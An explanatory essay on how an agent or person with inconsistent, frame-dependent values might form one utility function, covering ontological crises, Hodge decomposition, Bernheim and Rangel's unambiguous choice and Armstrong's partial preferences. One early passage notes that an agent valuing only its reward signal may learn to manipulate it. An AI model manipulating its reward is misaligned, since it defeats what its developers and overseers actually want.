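| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility |
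|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc thought this most plausible, though he allowed that, at a stretch, the agent might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than expected. The method also works when every square matters. If the old squares had been worth 0, 1, 3 and 10, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 2, 3 and 10.

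The translation isn't perfect, because the old model's four states cannot reproduce everything the new model's five can do. In the new model, moving right from square 3 always leads to square 4. If the same move is predicted by translating into the old model and back, de Blanc's numbers give only about a 36% chance of reaching square 4 and about a 50% chance of reaching square 5. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because almost anyone would agree on where the agent should stand. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, observes that writers on the subject typically choose such examples.

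An agent could avoid translation by valuing only its own observations, which stay the same when its model changes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that revise their beliefs about causes, suggests a related assumption that an agent can determine its own utility, whatever else it observes. De Blanc rejects valuing only observations because programmers care about what an agent does to the world. A reward signal is only a stand-in for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. A councillor who valued only her own feelings about the plan would not need to translate anything, but she would no longer value the homes or the streets.

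De Blanc's method also assumes that the agent already has a utility function, which the councillor lacks. Suppose her old model treats r1 and r2 as two separate states that look the same and never change, while the physical model has a single state for W. If the map gives r1 a probability of q, then W is worth 10q + 4(1 − q). The old model keeps r1 and r2 apart and the new one can't, so every map incurs a penalty, which is proportional to

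−log q − log(1 − q).

This is smallest when q is one half, so W is worth 7 and she votes for it. Now suppose her old model contains another description of the lost streets, r3, also worth 4. The best map then gives each description a probability of one third, and W is worth 6, the same as X. W's value has fallen because she has one more way to think about the streets, even though she cares about them no more than before.

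### Why people rarely notice the problem

Wei Dai applied de Blanc's idea to people in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). He imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects with properties such as shape and colour, and its utility function takes a list of these objects as input. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the utility function can't process the new input and the robot crashes.

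Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Their everyday models divide the world into the self, other people and "dumb matter", and treat all three as basic. In these models, pain works like a tag attached to a person. Someone can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from everything else. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

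Dai thinks people have learned physics without their values breaking down because they never really switched models. They keep the everyday model and use physics when they need a better prediction. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. Dai admires this approach but doubts that it will work in a future where people might have a huge number of copies or merge into group minds. The usual features of a person would then no longer occur together, as in Armstrong's model splintering.

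The *Ontological Crisis* entry on the discussion site LessWrong gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai disagrees, because someone who stops believing still sees a world of selves, other people and matter, which is much closer to her old model than a world of particles would be.

One commenter argued that values stated in everyday terms already apply to the physical world. A person's mind turns the world into an internal map and then turns the map into a value judgement, so the two steps together form a single process from the world to a value. That would explain why people still like apples after learning about atoms. But the combined process gives consistent values only if the first step produces the same map of a situation each time. The councillor's mind turns plan W into r1 or r2 depending on what somebody has just mentioned, so the process gives 10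 on one occasion and 4 on another.

Dai also suggests that there may be no good translation. Evolution assembled human world models piece by piece, and people who dislike moral arbitrariness will want a reason for converting them in any particular way, but there may be none. Another commenter had the opposite concern, that too many translations would satisfy such weak requirements.

### Later ways of translating between models

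The blogger niplav (2022) maps old states to new ones instead. Suppose an agent prefers a world with a piece of fruit to a world with nothing. When it learns that "fruit" covers both apples and tomatoes, the old fruit world maps to an apple world with weight 0.8 and a tomato world with weight 0.2, because apples are more typical fruit. The agent still prefers both to nothing, but its old preferences don't rank one above the other. It can complete its ranking by putting either one first, and each option requires only one new preference. A map like de Blanc's, which sent both new worlds back to "fruit", would make the agent indifferent between them, but its old values support indifference no more than they support either ranking.

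Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider an AI that has to learn what a person values from her feedback. They assume that she values a course of events by its features:

value = the sum of (strength of each feature × how much she likes it).

The AI may describe the same events with different features. Suppose it counts flats built, f, and old houses demolished, h, both in hundreds. The person values the net gain in homes, f − h, at 2 per hundred and the loss of old houses at −1 per hundred. Her total value is 2(f − h) − h, or 2f − 3h, so the AI can represent it by giving flats a weight of 2 and demolished houses a weight of −3. Lang and Forré prove that the AI's model can represent everything the person might value if a linear translation like this one connects its features to hers and fits her beliefs about what she observes.

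Those beliefs matter because she may misread a situation. In an earlier experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they gave the robot positive feedback. Lang and Forré would count this as approval of holding the ball. They assume, however, that each course of events has one true value for the person. They attribute her errors to false beliefs about its features, but the councillor has no false beliefs about W.

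Sometimes a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one model to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different concepts. For this guarantee, Alice's concept must satisfy two conditions. First, once she knows its value, she learns nothing more about one part by studying the other. Second, she can work out its value from either part alone. Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions for two distant portions of gas in a closed container. Alice can work out the temperature from either portion, and once she knows it, she learns almost nothing about one portion from the exact state of the other.

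Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob can then work out Alice's concept from his own, provided that his concept also explains everything the two parts have in common. Either part alone is enough to work out the value of Alice's concept, so the two parts share this value. Bob's concept accounts for everything they share, so it must contain the value too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. An agent that wants to keep a gas at 20°C could therefore carry its goal over to any new theory that explains the gas in this way, even one without atoms.

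Many concepts don't meet these conditions. For example, one street may reveal little about the character of a whole neighbourhood, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that "neighbourhood" will translate. Even a perfect translation of both "home" and "neighbourhood" wouldn't settle the councillor's vote, because she could find the families and the streets in the physical description and still give W two values.

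### One value, but is it the right one?

Once the councillor has one standard description of each plan and a fixed value for each, she has a utility function, and the developer can no longer sell her a swap by reminding her of the old streets. This is an improvement, but much worse rules would achieve it too. For example, she would also be consistent if she converted each plan into an exact list of building materials and valued it by the number of bricks.

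Kahneman and Tversky recommend framing a decision in more than one way to see whether the preference holds, and the same check can test a canonical description. Suppose the councillor's rule gives W a value of 10. She can think about the old streets again and ask whether she still accepts that number. If 4 still seems right to her, the rule has determined her vote without changing her mind about what the plan is worth.

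## How can conflicting values be combined into one?

The councillor can keep both of her values for plan W and combine them with a rule, instead of looking for a standard description. She values plan X at 6 however she describes it.

| Rule | W, from 10 and 4 | Result | W, after adding another 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | 7 | W wins | 6 | tie |
| lowest value | 4 | X wins | 4 | X wins |
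| unanimity | no single value | unranked | no single value | unranked |

Taking the average or the lowest value makes her consistent, because either method gives each plan one number. Under unanimity, one plan ranks above another only if it is better under every description. This avoids contradictions by leaving W and X unranked.

In the last two columns, she thinks of a third description, r3, "the loss of some familiar streets", and values W at 4 under it. The average falls to 6 and W ties with X, as it did under de Blanc's map. If she also valued W at 4 under a fourth description, the average would be 5.5 and W would rank below X.

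She could object that r2 and r3 are one description in different words and should count once, which would bring the average back to 7. But someone who favours X could answer that they are two, since one concerns a community and the other concerns buildings. To settle this, she has to decide how to describe her set of descriptions. That set also has more than one correct description, and these give W different averages, so she faces the original problem again, this time about the set.

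She could try to avoid the choice by averaging over every possible grouping of the plan's effects, but her vote would then depend on how finely she divides those effects. Suppose that W is worth 10 to her when she considers housing by itself and 4 when she groups it with other effects. With three effects (housing, streets and traffic), housing stands alone in 2 of the 5 groupings, so the average is 4 + 6 × 2/5 = 6.4 and W wins. If she lists noise as a fourth effect, housing stands alone in 5 of 15 groupings and the average is exactly 6. With a fifth effect, it stands alone in 15 of 52, the average is about 5.7, and X wins.

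She could also weight the descriptions unequally. If r1 has weight q and the others share the rest, W is worth 4 + 6q, which is more than 6 when q is above one third. So she can decide how to vote without exact weights, as long as she has a reason to put q above or below one third.

Repeating a description doesn't affect the lowest-value rule or the unanimity rule, but both depend on which descriptions she admits. Under the lowest-value rule, one harsh description that gave W a value of 1 would lower its combined value to 1. If she admitted enough strange descriptions, the unanimity rule would rank almost nothing.

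### Rankings that hold under every frame

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what those people choose, which is difficult when the choice depends on the frame. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a form of unanimity. They describe a choice by the set of available options and an "ancillary condition", such as the wording or the time of day, which may affect the choice but should not be counted by a planner as part of the options. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever the other options.

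Suppose the council can also build W+, which is W with a small park added. The councillor values W+ at 11 when she thinks of the families and at 5 when she thinks of the old streets. She never chooses W when she could have W+, so W+ P* W. She chooses W+ over X in one frame and X over W+ in the other, so P* doesn't rank those two. A planner acting for her can rule out W but cannot decide between W+ and X.

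We can measure the undecided area in money. Each pound is worth 1 to her, so W plus a payment beats X in both frames only if the payment is above £2, and X plus a payment beats W in both frames only if the payment is above £4. Because the two payments are added to opposite options, the undecided range is their sum, £6, which equals the gap between her two values for W. If the gap shrank to nothing, so would the range. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version of this, showing that their method approaches ordinary welfare economics as the inconsistencies become small.

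They also prove that P* never forms a circle. Suppose that A P* B, B P* C and C P* A, and the person has to choose one of the three. She can't choose B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available. That leaves her nothing to choose, so the circle is impossible. A planner who follows P* is therefore safe from a money pump.

The proof relies on knowing what a person would choose from all three options. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a when she sees them in pairs, which looks like a circle. Offered all three, she picks a. Because she chose a when c was available, c is not unambiguously chosen over a, so her unambiguous choices don't form a circle.

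If a person would choose an option from a set in some frame, P* never ranks another option in that set above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs. P* is therefore the best available rule for someone who refuses to overrule any choice, but the councillor may well want to overrule one of hers.

The method must distinguish frames from options, since otherwise "W while thinking of the families" could count as a separate option from W. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so its colour is part of the option. But the councillor's thoughts as she votes would be absent if a planner voted for her, so they are part of the frame, and W is a single option whatever she is thinking of.

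A planner may also exclude choices that rest on a mistake about the options. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before stepping into the road. Stepping out does not show that they prefer being hit, so Bernheim and Rangel would use the choices they make when they notice the traffic. The councillor makes no such mistake under r1 or r2, so the planner has no such reason to exclude either choice.

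One could also follow whatever a person chooses most often. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with this. People can create more variations of a frame, so the number of frames favoring each option means little, and a rare frame may be the one in which a person chooses best. The average had the first problem when the councillor thought of r3. Unanimity avoids that problem, but it doesn't determine how she should vote on W and X, and she still has to vote.

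### Repairing a circle with the fewest changes

So far, each description has ranked all the plans. The councillor may instead use a different description for each pair. Suppose there are three new plans, A, B and C. When she compares A with B, she thinks about homes and prefers A by 4. When she compares B with C, she thinks about old streets and prefers B by 2. When she compares C with A, she thinks about traffic and finds them equal.

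A money pump could cost her almost £6 a round. No utility function fits her comparisons, because if each plan had a single value, the margins from A to B, B to C and C back to A would add up to 0, but hers add up to 6.

The blogger niplav examines two ways to repair such preferences. One is to draw an arrow from each preferred option to the less preferred one, then look for the consistent ranking that requires the fewest added or removed arrows. To see how this can go wrong, suppose C gets a better bus route, so that the councillor slightly prefers it to A. She now prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these comparisons gives a consistent ranking:

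- Reversing A over B gives B, C, A.
- Reversing B over C gives C, A, B.
- Reversing C over A gives A, B, C.

Each repair reverses one arrow, and each plan ranks first under one of the repairs. The rule can't single out one repair because it doesn't account for how strong her preferences are. Reversing a margin of 4 counts as no worse than reversing her slight preference for C over A.

Such ties can be large. An agent with no preferences among five options is equally close to all 120 possible rankings. The search is also NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. With unlimited computation, the councillor could list all the closest rankings, but she would still have to choose one.

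If she prefers every plan in one group to every plan in another, all of the closest rankings preserve that. They may not preserve preferences that are consistent only within a smaller set of options. niplav imagines someone whose preferences among fruits are consistent, as are her preferences among dairy products, but who contradicts herself about food in general. Ideally, the repaired ranking would keep her preferences among fruits, but the ranking with the fewest changes may reverse some of them.

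A method could return several rankings and guarantee only that each consistent part of her preferences survives in at least one of them. niplav proves that this sometimes takes a very large number of rankings. Suppose she is comparing 20 groups of three plans. She prefers any plan in a higher group to any plan in a lower one, but within each group she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Taking one of these three comparisons from each group gives 3^20 combinations, all of them consistent. A ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in each group, so it can preserve at most 2^20 combinations. Preserving them all therefore takes at least 1.5^20 rankings, which is more than 3,300.

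### Hodge decomposition

The other repair uses the strength of each preference. It gives every plan a score, chosen so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the margins the councillor reported. "Close" means that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. If she has compared every pair, the calculation is simple: add up each plan's margins over the others, counting defeats as negative, and divide by the number of plans. For her original comparisons, with C and A equal, this gives:

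A: (4 + 0) / 3 = 4/3

B: (−4 + 2) / 3 = −2/3

C: (−2 + 0) / 3 = −2/3

| Comparison | Her margin | Margin between scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The margins now have two parts, one that comes from a utility function and one that is purely circular. In the circular part, each plan beats one rival by 2 and loses to the other by 2, so it favours none of them and she can drop it. The sizes of the two parts also show how inconsistent she was. The squares of her margins add up to 20, with 8 from the utility function and 12 from the circular part.

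A computer can find the scores quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of options. If the comparisons connect all the options, there is only one solution, apart from adding the same constant to every score. Here B and C get equal scores, although she preferred B by 2 when she compared them directly. If the council withdrew A, only that direct comparison would remain, and B would be ahead by 2. Her ranking of B and C therefore depends on whether A is on the list.

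Hodge decomposition doesn't solve the counting problem either. niplav uses a version called HodgeRank, which comes from work by Jiang and colleagues on combining many voters' ratings. It can combine them by averaging the voters' margins for each pair. If the councillor's descriptions are treated as voters, W leads X by 4 under r1 and trails by 2 under r2, so W wins by an average of 1. This is the same as comparing their average values, 7 and 6. Adding r3, where W also trails by 2, makes the average margin (4 − 2 − 2) / 3 = 0, so W and X tie.

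Voters can also manipulate the result. In an example from niplav, three voters each rate two of three options and produce a three-way tie. One voter then exaggerates her ratings and gives a low rating to the option she had left unrated, and her favourite wins. A developer could similarly increase W's average by describing the families vividly enough to raise r1's value from 10 to 13.

Minimising squared errors makes sense when the numbers are noisy measurements of one quantity. A surveyor whose measurements of a triangular field's three angles don't quite add up to 180 degrees should spread the error across all three. niplav mentions a neural network that recovered a correct ranking even when 10% of the comparisons were random. But the councillor's 10 and 4 are not noisy measurements of a true value, so 7 is a compromise between them, and the mathematics can't show that she should want a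 compromise.

Aird and Shovelain worked out a continuous version in 2020, which niplav summarises. They picture a person's possible situations as points on a map, with wealth along one axis and security along the other. An arrow at each point shows which change the person would like. If the arrows come from a utility function, they all point uphill on one landscape. If they swirl, the person can follow them back to her starting point, even though every step seems like an improvement. Helmholtz decomposition separates the swirl from the landscape, much as Hodge decomposition separates the circle from the scores.

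Inconsistent preferences over gambles are harder to repair. Someone might prefer a 75% chance of a park (and otherwise a car park) to a 25% chance, but prefer a 30% chance of the park to a 70% chance. A single margin between the park and the car park can't represent both preferences. niplav (2023) found no representation that covers every such inconsistency and that a computer can handle. Both repairs are meant to produce preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but niplav chose those axioms for convenience and doesn't endorse them as an ideal of rationality.

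### Building a utility function from mental models

Both repairs start from a list of comparisons. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote about model splintering, asks where the comparisons should come from. He wants to build a utility function for a person that an AI could safely act on. He argues that behaviour alone can't determine this function, because any action could come from either a preference for it or a bias towards it.

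Armstrong starts instead from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference belongs to a person's mental model of a situation and compares two possibilities that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. It also has a weight, which reflects how strongly the person feels. To find these preferences, he would ask short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind, since a long conversation could create new preferences.

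His original method turned each partial preference into a small utility function and added them up. Suppose someone prefers J to K, K to L, J to L, K to M and K to N, each with a weight of 1. For each comparison, the preferred option gains ½ and the other loses ½.

| Option | Adding up | Smallest squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 2/3 |
| K | 1 | 0 |
| L | −1 | −2/3 |
| M | −½ | −1 |
| N | −½ | −1 |

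Armstrong points out two defects in the sums. First, J and K tie, although she prefers J in their only direct comparison. K ties because it appears in more comparisons, and if she also preferred K to some option O, K's sum would exceed J's. Second, adding a preference that already follows from the others can change the difference between two sums. If she had compared only J with K and K with L, the sums for J and L would differ by 1. Adding her preference for J over L, which already followed from those comparisons, increases the difference to 2.

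He instead proposes choosing the utilities that minimize the squared errors, which is the idea behind Hodge decomposition. The right-hand column shows the result when K is set to 0. J is now above K, and J and L differ by 4/3, a compromise between the difference of 1 that she reported directly and the 2 that her other comparisons imply.

If she has never compared two groups of options, even indirectly, this method can't place one group relative to the other. Armstrong gives both groups the same average utility. He said this was because nothing was known that would distinguish them. This is a reasonable convention, but another one would produce a different ranking across the groups.

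The sum also depends on how each preference is scaled. *Toy model piece #2* compares a wish for one particular world with a wish to avoid one. Suppose there are 101 possible worlds, and each wish is scaled so that its values average 0 and its highest value is 1. The wish for a world gives it 1 and every other world −0.01. The wish to avoid a world gives it −100 and every other world 1. If both wishes concern the same world, the sum is −99 for that world and 0.99 for the rest, so the aversion outweighs the wish for it. The post's justification is that an aversion rules out only one world, while a wish for one world rules out all the others. If the gap between best and worst were instead set to 1 for both wishes, they would cancel exactly.

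Armstrong lets the person's preferences about her own preferences adjust the weights. Suppose the councillor wishes she were less nostalgic, and this halves the weight of r2. W then beats X by (4 − ½ × 2) / 1.5 = 2. If she instead distrusts anything she learned to value from developers, and this halves the weight of r1, the margin is (½ × 4 − 2) / 1.5 = 0 and the plans tie. These preferences give her a reason for the weights, which the plain average did not. But they can also conflict, and Armstrong admits that some refer to themselves in ways his method can't handle, such as a wish to reduce the weight of all simple wishes.

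He thinks people construct a utility function instead of discovering it, and that this involves some arbitrary choices, so he doesn't claim the result would be a person's true utility function. He hopes these choices won't matter much, because strong and general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, would exclude the worst results whatever the details. That may be enough to prevent a disaster, but it won't help with W and X, where small changes in the weights reverse the vote.

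One critic doubted that the method could work at all for some values. He valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and he didn't expect ordinary machine learning to find out. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, but thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage, in which the AI works out what the person's concepts refer to.

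### Does the order of reflection matter?

All these rules take the councillor's values as given, though Armstrong's method can change how much each one counts. But she may change the values themselves if she thinks about both descriptions. She may decide that thinking of 500 grateful families made her take the demolition too lightly, and lower the 10 to 5. She may even conclude that W is worth 3, which no average of 10 and 4 could give. She would then have one value she accepts, instead of a compromise that seems wrong to her under both descriptions.

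But she may reach a different value if she starts somewhere else. Suppose that she revises one value at a time, each time moving it halfway towards the other, until the two meet. If she starts with her value under r1, the steps are:

| Step | Value under r1 | Value under r2 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 10 | 4 |
| revise r1 | 7 | 4 |
| revise r2 | 7 | 5.5 |
| revise r1 | 6.25 | 5.5 |
| revise r2 | 6.25 | 5.875 |

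The values meet at 6, and W ties with X. If she revises r2 first instead, its value rises to 7 in the first step, and the two values eventually meet at 8. With steps of two thirds instead of one half, they would meet at 5.5 or 8.5 depending on the order, so the order would determine her vote. In both cases, the value she revises first changes more, because the gap is widest at the start.

Revising both values at the same time would remove the effect of order. If each moved halfway, they would meet at 7, which is the average again and would change if she added r3. With unlimited computation, she could predict the result of every order before she began, but she would still need another rule to choose between an order that leaves her valuing W at 6 and one that leaves her valuing it at 8.

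Real reflection may not work like this. A good argument can persuade someone no matter when she hears it, and if a single consideration settled the matter for her, she would reach the same value whichever description she started from. The experiments don't show how often that happens. LeBoeuf and Shafir's more thoughtful students were more consistent, but largely because they kept to their first answers, as one would expect if order mattered.

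Armstrong also worries that if people reflect for a very long time, their values might drift at random before settling. That is partly why he prefers short questions about what a person values now, so his method can miss a change of mind that the person would welcome. Someone who wants to believe any long argument that convinces her has a problem, because different long arguments might convince her of opposite things.

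Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, reflection on both descriptions could count as one more frame. If the councillor chose W in that frame, P* would still leave W and X unranked, because she would choose X when thinking only of the old streets. A planner could discard that choice only with evidence that she had misunderstood her options when she made it, but she had understood them.

She can still use unanimity in a more limited way, by reflecting in several orders and keeping only the rankings that are the same each time. She would probably always rank W+ above W. If she also ranked W above X in every order, she would have a better reason to vote for W than an average could provide. If she didn't, she would know that her vote depended on where she started.
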